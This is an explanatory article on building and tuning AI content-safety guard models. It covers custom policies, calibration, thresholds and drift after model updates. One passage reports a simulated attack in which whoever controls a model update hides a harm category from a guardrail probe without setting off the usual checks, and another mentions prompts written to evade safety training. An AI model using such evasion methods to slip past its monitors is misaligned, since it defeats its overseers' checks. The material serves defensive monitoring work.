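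The newest models from IBM and NVIDIA can either give a quick verdict or reason first. According to Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, IBM's model can judge text against built-in or user-written criteria, but it supports only English, and users should test their own criteria before production. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, released in June 2026, also enforces custom policies and covers images and several languages. For a smaller related model, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* recommends leaving reasoning off for standard categories and turning it on for complex or novel policies.

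### Tests that change the rules

A model can score well on a custom policy without following it if the policy forbids what the model already classifies as harmful. Better tests therefore change the policy while keeping the message the same.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, leaving the others in place, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, answered correctly 64% of the time, or 82% when allowed to reason first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard built to accept custom policies, was correct only 36% of the time and seems to have kept flagging conversations that no remaining rule forbade. Qwen3-4B's score without reasoning may overstate how well it follows a policy, since its F1 with the complete policy was just 27%, and a model that rarely flags anything will score well on this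 test.

The order of the rules also affected the verdicts, although it shouldn't. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Across four models, verdicts stayed the same for 66% to 89% of messages. Removing the policy altogether cut accuracy by 12 to 20 points, so the models use it to some extent.

Alibaba's two tests suggest which policy changes are hardest. In one, an online shop added new prohibitions, and in the other, the policy widened or narrowed existing categories.

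| Model | New rules: recall | New rules: precision | Changed categories: recall | Changed categories: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |

When the policy added prohibitions, the models' mistakes were nearly all misses. When it changed categories, they were mostly false alarms, perhaps because the models kept flagging content that the policy now allowed. If so, the bank's new advice category will probably miss some violations, while a security company that wants to allow discussion of malware will probably see too many blocks. Alibaba designed both tests and trained its model on the same three kinds of rule change, so the model's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard should be treated with some caution. A larger general model with reasoning did at least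 as well.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. The easiest policies contain about 16 separate rules. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if the user mentions a deadline. The hardest policies have a similar structure but use invented concepts, so knowledge of ordinary safety categories is little help. A model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven. The table shows success rates in per cent.

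| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Most companies need much less than this. A bank mainly wants to know whether a message breaks its advice rule, and few real policies use invented concepts. But exceptions are common, and the bank's category has several. On policies with exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard failed almost completely until the researchers asked about one rule at a time and included the relevant exceptions, which raised its score to 42%. Databricks also recommends writing one prompt per concern. Asking about each rule separately takes more calls, about 29 per conversation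 for an average policy at the middle level.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a common error on separate rules was to match a keyword without checking who said it or whether the speaker was denying it. For the bank, a model making this error could flag "I can't tell you to buy that fund" as a violation. Language models produced the conversations, policies and most of the labels, though domain experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they sampled.

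Image classifiers have a similar problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that models often recognise a risky picture but don't consistently change their verdict when the policy changes. Together, the tests are fairly strong evidence that today's models mix the written policy with a built-in notion of harm. A company can easily check for this by deleting a rule from its prompt and counting how many past violations of that rule the model still flags.

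### What a run-time policy costs in time and money

Reasoning is the main source of delay. Li and colleagues timed several models on a single high-end GPU, one message at a time. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.24 seconds without reasoning and 8.4 seconds with it. DynaGuard-4B took 0.23 seconds and DynaGuard-8B took 1.3 seconds, while GuardReasoner-8B, which always writes out its reasoning, took 4.0 seconds. The team's own model, LPG-4B, reasons in internal states instead of words and took 0.75 seconds. A customer would hardly notice a quarter of a second, but spending eight seconds checking the question and another eight checking the answer would make a support chat painfully slow.

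OpenAI runs its internal version of the reasoning model only on texts that small, fast classifiers with high recall have flagged as possibly relevant. In some cases the check runs in the background while the user already has the reply. That could work for the bank's low-severity requests, but it is a poor fit for replies that give advice, since the customer might act on the advice before the check finishes.

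Hosted services charge for each check. Databricks, for example, bills for the tokens in the policy, the message and the verdict. It allows up to 30 seconds per check and blocks the message if the check fails. It also limits a custom policy to 5,000 characters and shows the classifier only one message, so the bank could not use it to catch replies like "yes, that sounds sensible".

A newer type of product may lower the price. *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) describes TypeSafe AI's Jev, which takes a set of questions and returns choices or yes/no answers with probabilities, rather than generating text. It typically responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, according to the company. An independent comparison, Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026), put its cost at $0.04 per 1,000 decisions, against $0.24 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.26 for Google's Gemini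 3.1 Flash-Lite. At those prices, a company that checked a million questions and a million answers a month would pay about $80 with Jev and about $500 with either of the others. The comparison covered 534 general decisions, not safety classification, so a long policy could cost more and the accuracy may differ.

### Fine-tuning on examples

A company with enough labelled messages can train a classifier to apply its policy. The classifier can then classify new messages without having the policy in its input or reasoning about it each time. Labelling accounts for most of the cost, and the classifier goes out of date when the policy changes.

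Roblox reduced the labelling work by generating much of its data. Its engineers gave a language model the policy document and asked for prompts that might lead a chatbot to break it. Three other models wrote responses, and further models labelled the results. This produced about 174,000 examples. Public datasets brought the total to 384,233, and the team used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight GPUs. By Roblox's own measurement, the model takes about 0.87 seconds per check.

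On Roblox's own test, the full model had an F1 of 79.6%, against 20.3% for a version trained without the synthetic examples. Those examples came from the same policy as the test, so the result is much better evidence that training on a company's own policy works, even with machine-written examples, than that the model adapts to unfamiliar policies. The automatic labels also contain errors. GPT-4o, which the team used as a reference for its labelling models, caught 90% of the violations that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 9% of permitted exchanges.

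Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, found a similar benefit for assistants that use tools. They built simulated workplaces with ten families of policies, recorded tool calls that obeyed or broke them, and trained a guard on those calls. The best setup with a guard cut the success rate of attacks by 40–44% compared with putting the policy in the assistant's own prompt, and it also rejected fewer harmless actions. They tested on 254 scenarios kept out of training, although these came from the same ten policy families.

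IBM used real data for its self-harm detector. DeLuca and colleagues trained a first version on posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, then ran it on more than 156 million records from internal chatbot logs. People checked only the messages it flagged. The false alarms became a third class, "neutral", which gave the final detector examples of harmless text that resembles self-harm content. The bank could do something similar with its advice category, perhaps using gpt-oss-safeguard for the first pass. However, reviewers never see the violations that the first detector misses, so those can't be used to train the second. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged messages would catch some of them.

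If the bank later decides that rankings of funds count as advice, it has to relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier. Adapters make this easier. They are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for one task without changing its original weights. IBM offers them for Granite Guardian.

### Rules and similarity search for narrow matters

Some violations have a recognisable form, and using a language model to find them takes more computation than necessary. A card number is a string of digits of a known length, so a pattern can match it almost instantly. IBM's detector for personal data combines such patterns with other rules and small classifiers, and covers 13 types of information. The patterns need no training data, and an engineer can see exactly why one matched.

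Similarity search handles slightly less exact matters. The system converts a message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for stored examples with similar numbers. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails uses this method to recognise what a user is asking for. Adding a new case can be as simple as storing another example, but the results depend on how well the examples cover what people write.

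IBM has a version that helps protect confidential documents, which most standard taxonomies don't cover. The organisation using it first supplies the documents it wants to protect. A similarity search finds the passages closest to a message, and a slower comparison then looks for the same or nearly the same wording. This would probably catch an employee who pasted two paragraphs of a merger plan into a chatbot, but it might well miss one who described the merger in her own words.

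Rules also take a long time to write. In one project on assistants that handle medical records, researchers wrote code by hand for only 23 of a policy's 88 rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) instead describes software that translates a written policy into executable rules. With the 23 handwritten rules in force, the translated policy still detected violations of the other rules in 167 of 300 recorded runs. The method seems best suited to actions, such as ordering a drug above a certain dose, because no pattern of words or numbers will reliably separate an explanation of bonds from a recommendation to buy them.

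Rules can also determine when to call a slower model. ROOST's Osprey, an open-source rules engine, handles clear cases such as keyword matches. OpenAI suggests that Osprey pass only ambiguous cases to gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Several detectors under one policy layer

Most companies will need more than one of these methods and a way to combine their results. The bank could check for card numbers with a pattern matcher, for threats with a vendor's classifier and for investment advice with a model that reads the bank's policy. In IBM's OneShield, the detectors run in parallel, and a component called the policy manager combines their results once they have all finished.

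Keeping detection separate from action makes the policy easier to change. OneShield has templates for different laws, such as the European and Californian privacy rules, which define personal data differently. The same detector can find a customer's address in either jurisdiction, and the template determines whether to mask it. If the bank wanted to replace a block with a warning, it would change the policy manager, not the detectors.

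The total delay is roughly that of the slowest detector. DeLuca and colleagues report that their slowest detector, the one for personal data, averages 0.521 milliseconds on prompts of up to 150 tokens. That is surprisingly fast for a service that also runs neural networks, and the unit may be wrong. The detectors can run without a GPU, though each typically has five copies in memory. Adding even one reasoning model would make every customer wait several seconds, unless the system called it only for selected messages.

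False alarms also add up. If five detectors each wrongly flag 1% of permitted messages, and their errors are independent, about 4.9% of permitted messages will trigger at least one. A policy manager can wrongly block fewer messages by requiring two findings before it blocks, but it will then miss more violations. It also can't make up for a missing detector, so a rule against investment advice will have no effect if nothing in the system recognises such advice.

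### Choosing a route

The bank has 100 labelled messages, a definition that will probably change after the first few weeks, and customers who expect quick answers. It could sensibly start with a run-time policy and use reasoning only on messages that a faster check has flagged. The bank will collect more labels as reviewers correct the verdicts. Once it has several thousand and the definition has settled, a trained classifier is likely to be faster and more accurate. A pattern matcher can detect card numbers from the first day.

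| Route | Labelled data | How often the policy can change | Time per message | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's categories | None, beyond a test set | Any time, within the vendor's list | Usually well under a second | Common harms such as hate and violence |
| Run-time policy, no reasoning | A few examples for the prompt and a test set | Daily if necessary | About 0.2 to 1.3 seconds in Li and colleagues' tests | New categories with short, simple rules |
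| Run-time policy with reasoning | A few examples for the prompt and a test set | Daily if necessary | About 4 to 8 seconds in the same tests | Rules with exceptions, background checks, labelling old messages |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Thousands to tens of thousands, some of them synthetic | Every few months, since each change means new labels and training | About 0.9 seconds for Roblox's 8B model, less for small classifiers | Stable policies and heavy traffic |
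| Rules and similarity search | None for patterns, stored examples or documents for search | Any time, one rule or example at a time | Milliseconds for patterns, longer for document search | Card numbers, copied documents, limits on actions |
| Several detectors under one policy layer | Whatever each detector needs | Actions at any time, detectors at their own pace | As long as the slowest detector | Companies with several kinds of risk or several jurisdictions |

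## Setting the threshold at which content is blocked

Once the bank has a classifier for personal investment advice, it has to choose the score at which the system blocks a message. Keeping 0.5 or the vendor's default is also a choice. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if blocking an innocent customer is exactly as harmful as missing a violation, which is rarely true.

### Where a score comes from

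A guard model built on a language model chooses its verdict by giving every possible next token a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. Software can take the logits for "safe" and "unsafe", written z below, ignore the rest, and turn the two into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes an open-source guardrail platform that calculates p, the probability of "unsafe", by applying a softmax to the logits of "unsafe" and "safe" for the first token the model writes. If "unsafe" has a logit of 4 and "safe" a logit of 1, p is about 0.95.

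The method requires access to the model's token probabilities. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, compared models that identify risky accounts on the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, but had to leave out Claude, Doubao and GLM because those services did not return these probabilities. Some of the platform's labels begin with the same token, so the team reads the score at the first token where the labels differ.

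Other classifiers have a separate output layer, a small set of weights that turns the model's internal representation of a message into a number. ResponseGuard, a fast classifier from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compares that representation with two reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content, all learned in training. The difference between its similarity to the safe and harmful vectors gives the probability. ResponseGuard generates no text, so it needs only one pass through the model.

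A severity grade measures how bad the content is, not how likely it is to be a violation. Microsoft grades text as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. One of its examples of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has thought about self-harm since a friend's suicide and asks for advice. A classifier could assign a 100% probability that this message concerns self-harm, but few companies would want to block it.

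### What the hosted services let a company set

The named levels on hosted services differ in what they measure, as well as in whether "High" is strict or lenient.

| Service | What it measures | Strictest setting | Most lenient setting, short of off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | Severity | Low | High |
| Amazon Bedrock | Confidence that the content is harmful | High | Low |
| Google's Gemini filters | Probability; Google Cloud also offers severity | Block most | Block few |
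| OpenAI's moderation service | A score for each category | The developer decides | The developer decides |

On Azure, "Low" is the strictest setting because it flags content of low severity and above. Microsoft's documentation labels it "least restrictive" and labels "High" "most restrictive", so administrators should rely on the described behaviour and test it. The default is medium for all four categories, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, and only Microsoft-approved customers can switch a category off. A company can also set the service to return severity grades without blocking anything.

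AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes four levels of confidence, from none to high, in each of six categories. The filters can classify the same message as hate with high confidence and as an insult with low confidence. A company can set different filter strengths for customers' questions and the assistant's answers. That would suit the bank, which treats a request for investment advice as far less serious than a reply that gives it.

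According to Google's *Safety settings*, the additional filters on the Gemini API are off by default, and the "Block few" setting blocks only content with a high probability of being unsafe. Probability is separate from severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", which describes worse violence. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a Google Cloud version that scores both probability and severity in each category. The developer chooses which score the threshold applies to, and the default is probability, according to Google's *SafetySetting*.

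OpenAI's moderation service returns a score for each category, which developers compare with a threshold in their own code. Wang and Li, who offer a rival product, count the lack of a sensitivity setting as a drawback, though developers can add one with a few lines of code. A more serious problem is that a hosted service's score may not be a true probability. For this reason, Liu, Huang and colleagues excluded hosted services from their tests in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024).

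A company can estimate how often messages at a given confidence level break its own policy by labelling a sample of them. If 60 of 200 messages that Bedrock classifies with medium confidence break a bank's rule, the bank can treat "medium" as a probability of about 30%. The same method works for a severity grade.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a message is a violation, C_FP the cost of blocking a permitted message, and C_FN the cost of letting a violation through. If the system blocks the message, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it lets the message through, the expected cost is p × C_FN. The system should block when blocking costs no more than letting the message through:

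(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the rule is to block when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose the bank estimates that each wrongly blocked message costs it £4, because some affected customers phone instead. A reply that gives investment advice costs £76 on average in complaints and staff time. An insult that reaches the assistant costs only £1, since no person has to read it.

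| | Investment advice in a reply | Insult from a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong block | £4 | £4 |
| Cost of a miss | £76 | £1 |
| Threshold | 4 / 80 = 0.05 | 4 / 5 = 0.80 |
| Expected cost of blocking when p = 0.3 | £2.80 | £2.80 |
| Expected cost of letting through when p = 0.3 | £22.80 | £0.30 |
| Decision when p = 0.3 | Block | Let through |

Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so the bank doesn't need exact sums in pounds if its managers can agree that one missed piece of advice is about as bad as 19 wrongly blocked replies. The rule also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If blocking a real violation does have a cost, C_FN should be the extra cost of letting the violation through instead of blocking it.

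A single threshold for both advice and rudeness would be a poor compromise. At 0.5, the bank would miss much of the advice and still block too many customers for rudeness. Classifiers can also make different mistakes in each category. The security company Sangfor found that its classifier erred in opposite directions on two threats.

### Choosing a threshold from a false positive budget

Many companies would find it easier to decide what share of permitted messages they are willing to block. Suppose a bank accepts a false positive rate of 1%. It collects permitted messages from its live traffic, scores them, and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach. For a false positive rate of a, the threshold is the (1 − a) quantile of these scores. With 1,000 permitted messages, a 1% rate puts the threshold near the tenth-highest score.

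Ten messages are a rather weak basis for a threshold. The true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7% through sampling error alone. With a sample of 5,000 messages, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. The bank has labelled only 100 so far, so the threshold would rest on a single message and the true rate could be nearly 4%.

Collecting a few thousand permitted messages takes little manual review, because most live messages are permitted and only the highest-scoring ones affect the threshold. The bank could score 5,000 unlabelled messages and have reviewers read the 200 or so with the highest scores and remove any real violations.

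Skipping the review of supposedly benign prompts can leave the threshold far too high. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, deliberately put ten harmful prompts among 1,000 supposedly benign ones. The new threshold was so high that the classifier caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. They chose the highest-scoring harmful prompts, so ten typical ones would probably raise the threshold less.

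The quantile rule controls false alarms but doesn't measure what share of violations the classifier will catch. The bank needs labelled violations to estimate that share, which may be low even when AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is high. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted message. On one public dataset, Shire and Kim's classifiers had an AUROC of about 0.92 but caught only 37% to 42% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

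Xiaohongshu sets a target for precision instead, because a wrong decision penalises an innocent user. Wu and colleagues measured what share of risky accounts a model could catch while at least 95% of the accounts it flagged were risky. Their model caught 71.3%. A version without the extra training on the platform's policies caught 56.2%, even though its average F1 across the classes was slightly higher, at 81.9% against 80.4%. A company choosing between them on F1 would therefore have picked the model that catches fewer risky accounts at 95% precision. However, about 60% of the test accounts were risky, so the same threshold would give lower precision where violations are rarer.

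### When the score has to be a real probability

The quantile rule uses only the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change which messages the system blocks. The cost rule treats the score as a probability, so it works only if the classifier is calibrated.

Suppose the bank's classifier is overconfident, and only 60% of the messages it scores 0.9 for insults are insults. With a threshold of 0.80, the system blocks them all, at an expected cost of 0.4 × £4 = £1.60 each. Letting them through would have cost 0.6 × £1 = £0.60. The bank calculated its threshold correctly but compared it with the classifier's score of 0.9 instead of the true probability of 0.6. Even a calibrated score needs correcting if violations are much rarer in live traffic than in the data used to calibrate it.

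The usual measure of the problem is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a classifier's verdicts into bins by confidence, which here means the probability the classifier gives to its own verdict, whether safe or unsafe. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of verdicts that were correct, then average the gaps:

ECE = sum over bins of (messages in bin / all messages) × |share correct − average confidence|

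Suppose a classifier judges 100 messages. On 80 of them, its confidence averages 95%, but it judges 68 correctly, or 85%. On the other 20, its confidence averages 65%, and it judges 13 correctly, also 65%. Its ECE is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%. Because ECE is an average over all messages, a low ECE doesn't guarantee that scores near the bank's threshold of 0.05 are accurate.

Temperature scaling is a simple repair that divides every logit by a single number T, which an engineer fits on labelled messages. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards 0.5. With T = 2, the logits of 4 and 1 from the earlier example become 2 and 0.5, and p falls from 0.95 to 0.82. If the bank's classifier needed T = 2, the correct raw-score threshold would be about 0.003 instead of 0.05 for investment advice, and about 0.94 instead of 0.80 for insults.

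Scaling doesn't change how a classifier ranks messages, so it can't fix a poor ranking. Wu and colleagues used a similar method to reduce their model's expected calibration error from 17.6% to 2.9%, but its recall at 95% precision didn't change. They kept the raw scores in production because they set their thresholds from the ranking.

#### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu and colleagues tested 9 guard models on 12 public benchmarks in 2024. The models are old, but the study is the broadest of its kind discussed here. Average expected calibration error on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On responses, the lowest average was 11.4%. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence of 90% to 100%, far more often than their accuracy justified.

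A classifier can have a high F1 score and still be poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get around safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which language model had written the response. For the first Llama Guard, ECE ranged from 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 to 49.4% on responses from Solar. A company that changes its main model may therefore need to recalibrate its classifier, even if the classifier is the same.

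Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling was more useful for responses, while contextual calibration worked better for prompts. Contextual calibration needs no labelled messages. It gives the model an input with no real content to estimate its general bias towards one label, then corrects for that bias.

Newer results are better, but mostly for classifiers tested on the kind of data they were trained for. ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) reports 1.1% for a small model trained to tell legal questions from real violations, against 13.1% for a simpler classifier based on word counts, but the test had only 607 messages. SIRF's extra training raised ECE from 12.8% to 17.6%, so newer models aren't reliably better calibrated. The bank would have to measure calibration on its own messages before using the cost rule.

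### Why reasoning leaves so little to adjust

Neither rule works well if nearly all the scores share the same one or two values. The ResponseGuard study of July 2026 found this problem in GuardReasoner-VL, the reasoning guard mentioned earlier. 99.8% of its scores were zero or one, and it lost most of its recall at a strict false positive rate.

This can happen when many messages have the same score. Suppose 5% of permitted messages score exactly 1. A threshold of 1 flags all of them, five times as many as the bank allows. A higher threshold would flag none of them, but it would also miss every real violation that scores 1. Temperature scaling doesn't separate messages with identical scores.

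The likely cause is that the model has already reached its conclusion by the time it writes "harmful" or "unharmful", so the probability of that word mostly reflects whether it fits the preceding text. Wu and colleagues avoid scores taken after written reasoning for much the same reason. Running the guard several times and counting its "harmful" verdicts would probably help little. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that the verdict changed on only 2.5% of text cases when the guard reasoned afresh. Most messages would therefore still score zero or one.

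The finding covers only one reasoning guard, and other models may behave differently. ResponseGuard, which doesn't reason, returned a verdict in 68 milliseconds, compared with 10 seconds for the reasoning guard, and was slightly more accurate on responses, with an F1 of 77.3% against 76.6%. The reasoning guard scored higher on prompts, 78.7% against 75.9%, mostly because of images. For a text assistant with a strict limit on false positives, the version without reasoning looks like the better starting point.

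Thresholds need more care when a classifier checks an answer repeatedly as it streams, because each check is another chance to block a benign answer by mistake. ResponseGuard can run after every sentence, and in a test it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished. But with a threshold of 0.5, it also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. A company can allow for this by taking the highest score within each permitted answer and applying the quantile rule to those scores.

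### Decisions with more than two outcomes

A company doesn't have to choose between blocking a message and letting it through. It can also send doubtful cases to a person or a better model, and the cost rule extends easily to this. If a review costs C_R and always gives the right answer, it is worthwhile only when it costs less than either immediate decision:

C_R < p × C_FN and C_R < (1 − p) × C_FP

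At £1 a review, the bank should review possible investment advice when p is between 1/76, or about 0.013, and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. It should let replies below that range through and block those above it. For insults, a review costs as much as the miss it would prevent, so the bank should never pay for one. Real reviewers make mistakes and keep customers waiting, which narrows the range.

#### A third label, and an objection to it

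Some classifiers have a category between safe and unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one called "controversial", which covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. A company can run the model in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

Few examples in the training data were labelled controversial, so the team used models to label more. It split the data in half and trained two models on each half, making one cautious and the other permissive by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial if the two models disagreed. The label therefore reflects cases that are borderline for a model, which may not be the cases that people or companies disagree about.

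The best mode depends on the benchmark. These are F1 scores, in per cent, for the 8-billion-parameter version on English prompts.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| Average over all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The Qwen team reports an average of 90.0% for this model, but that figure takes the better mode's score on each benchmark. A company has to pick one mode for its traffic, and either mode alone averages about 86%. The large gaps between the modes on ToxicChat and Aegis also suggest that the benchmarks use different thresholds for harmful content, so the right mode for a company depends on its policy.

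Wang and Li object that the third label leads to more human review, and that a company must accept or reject all controversial content together. OpenGuardrails gives a score between 0 and 1. Each request can specify which categories to check and how sensitively, so one installation could serve both a bank and a creative-writing site. However, the published design has one sensitivity threshold per request and does not clearly allow one per category. A company that wanted a threshold of 0.05 for advice and 0.80 for insults might have to send each message twice.

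The objection is only partly convincing. A threshold doesn't settle doubtful cases any better than strict or loose mode does, and neither mode requires human review. A continuous score does let a company adjust the threshold in small steps. Qwen3Guard could probably provide such a score, although Wang and Li say it can't because its answer begins with the word "Safety" instead of a verdict. Software could calculate the score from the probabilities for the next word, as Wu and colleagues do with their labels.

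Wang and Li say that higher sensitivity in OpenGuardrails means acting on less certain signs of harm, which requires a lower threshold. But they give 0.3 as the "low" value and 0.7 as the "high" one. If "low" and "high" describe sensitivity, the values are reversed.

#### Acting only on the confident cases

At Xiaohongshu, an older model first flags suspicious accounts, and SIRF then sorts them into "black" (risky), "white" (benign) and "gray" (borderline). The platform automatically escalates the accounts that SIRF confidently labels black and releases those it confidently labels white. All other accounts, including every gray one, stay under the restrictions the older model triggered.

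Wu and colleagues tried setting a threshold for gray too, but no model they tested identified more than 19.2% of gray accounts at 95% precision. They argue this is expected because borderline cases get middling scores. In production, the system escalates about 10% of the flagged accounts. The accounts it releases are equivalent to about 20% of the older model's false positives. The company doesn't publish absolute numbers or exact thresholds, so outsiders can't check these results.

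#### A cheap first stage with a very low threshold

The delivery company DoorDash checks millions of chat messages between customers and couriers each day. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes DoorDash's first system, which had three stages. A free moderation service with an extremely low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A fast language model examined the rest, and only 0.2% of messages reached a slower, more precise model, which scored profanity, threats and sexual content from 0 to 5. If a customer's abusive message scored 4 or more in at least two categories, the courier could cancel the order.

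The cost rule explains why the first threshold is low. A false alarm at that stage only triggers a second check, but a threat that the first stage clears goes straight to the courier. If a second check costs a tenth of a cent and a missed threat costs $10, the threshold should be about 0.0001. The later models don't check anything the first one clears, so the system can't have higher recall than its first stage. Pereira doesn't report the first stage's recall.

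After several months DoorDash had about 10 million data points, which it used to train an internal model that replaced the first two stages. The new model handles 99.8% of messages by itself, usually in under 300 milliseconds. The rest can take up to three seconds. DoorDash reports that low- and medium-severity incidents fell by half after it launched SafeChat, which also checks images and calls. Without a control group, though, it's hard to know how much of the fall the system caused.

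DoorDash's experience with images shows why separate categories help. The first image service it tried returned only broad categories and produced too many false positives in a two-week trial in shadow mode. The company switched to a model with finer subcategories, each with its own confidence score, and adjusted the thresholds separately. This corrected most of the earlier false positives.

Unlike DoorDash's, the first stage of Chen's system can block messages as well as clear them. If this fast classifier is at least 70% confident in either verdict, its decision stands. Otherwise, a larger model decides. Chen chose the 70% threshold on separate validation data by minimising errors, with an extra penalty for false alarms and a limit on the average delay. In a live test of only 130 questions, the first stage settled 123, and the system as a whole made one mistake (99.2% accuracy) and took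 42 milliseconds on average.

### When the model changes and the threshold stays

A threshold can become wrong when the model behind the scores changes. Shire and Kim measured this in November 2026 for probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations while it processes a message. Probes take very little compute to run, but an update to the main model changes the activations they read.

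The researchers trained each probe on the old version of a model and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then switched to the new version without changing the probe or the threshold. They did this for 16 updates to public models and tested two of those updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 tests. They repeated each test with five versions of the probe and 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts. They counted a change as damage if the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

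| | Tests | Rate at least doubled | Rate fell by at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, mostly a raw model replaced by its chat version | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Second group, new releases and later training steps | 9 | 2 | 1 |

In the worst case, an update to Mistral-7B raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The company would see a sudden wave of blocked customers in its logs. It is harder to notice when the probe starts missing more harmful prompts. Updating the chat version of Mistral-7B from version 0.1 to 0.2 almost eliminated false positives, but it also reduced the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 74% to 37%.

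Few companies would replace a raw model with its chat version in production, so the second group is more relevant. Four of its nine tests involved ordinary new releases of chat models. The false positive rate more than doubled in one of these, fell sharply in another, and stayed within the limits in the other two. Four releases are too few to estimate how often such large changes occur, but they show that these changes can occur with routine updates.

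The probes could still tell harmful prompts from benign ones. In the worst case, AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. The updates had mainly shifted the scores and changed their spread. AUROC is a poor warning sign for such changes because if every score rises by the same amount, the order stays the same and so AUROC does too, but more permitted messages cross the old threshold. Across many layers of the models in the first group, a check for a large drop in AUROC caught only 2% of the damaging changes. Counting how many stored benign prompts reached the threshold caught 94% and raised a false alarm for 11% of the harmless changes.

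Shire and Kim reset the threshold by scoring the stored benign prompts with the new model and applying the quantile rule again, which required no new labels. In all nine tests of the first group, this brought the false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target in relative terms, so a 1% target gave a rate between 0.98% and 1.02%. Recall didn't always recover fully. In the worst case it ended at 35%, down from 40% before the update.

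Checking stored benign prompts can't reveal every problem. Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harm from the probe. The attack succeeded in one of three categories, in three of five attempts, without triggering either the AUROC check or a check on benign scores. A check on labelled harmful prompts from each category detected it, but they added that check after seeing the attack.

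A separate guard model doesn't read the main model's activations, so these numbers don't apply to it directly. The same problem can still arise when the guard model's developer releases a new version, and a hosted filter may change without a separate version number. Google, for example, does not version its configurable filters separately from its models, so a company that moves to a newer Gemini model may get a different filter under the same setting. The bank could catch most such changes by storing several thousand permitted messages and a smaller set of labelled violations from each category, then rescoring both before it switches to a new version.

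## Why rare violations make benchmark scores misleading

A classifier's threshold determines its recall and false positive rate, but its precision also depends on prevalence, the share of messages that are violations. Public safety benchmarks often contain almost as many violations as permitted messages, while perhaps one message in a thousand is a violation in a company's live traffic. A classifier with the same recall and false positive rate in both settings can have an F1 of 94% on the benchmark and 8% on live traffic.

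### Precision from the error rates and the prevalence

Let r be recall, f the false positive rate and p the prevalence. The chance that a random message is a violation and gets flagged is r × p. The chance that it is permitted and gets flagged anyway is f × (1 − p). Precision is r × p divided by the sum of the two, so

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Combining this with recall gives

F1 = 2rp / (rp + f(1 − p) + p)

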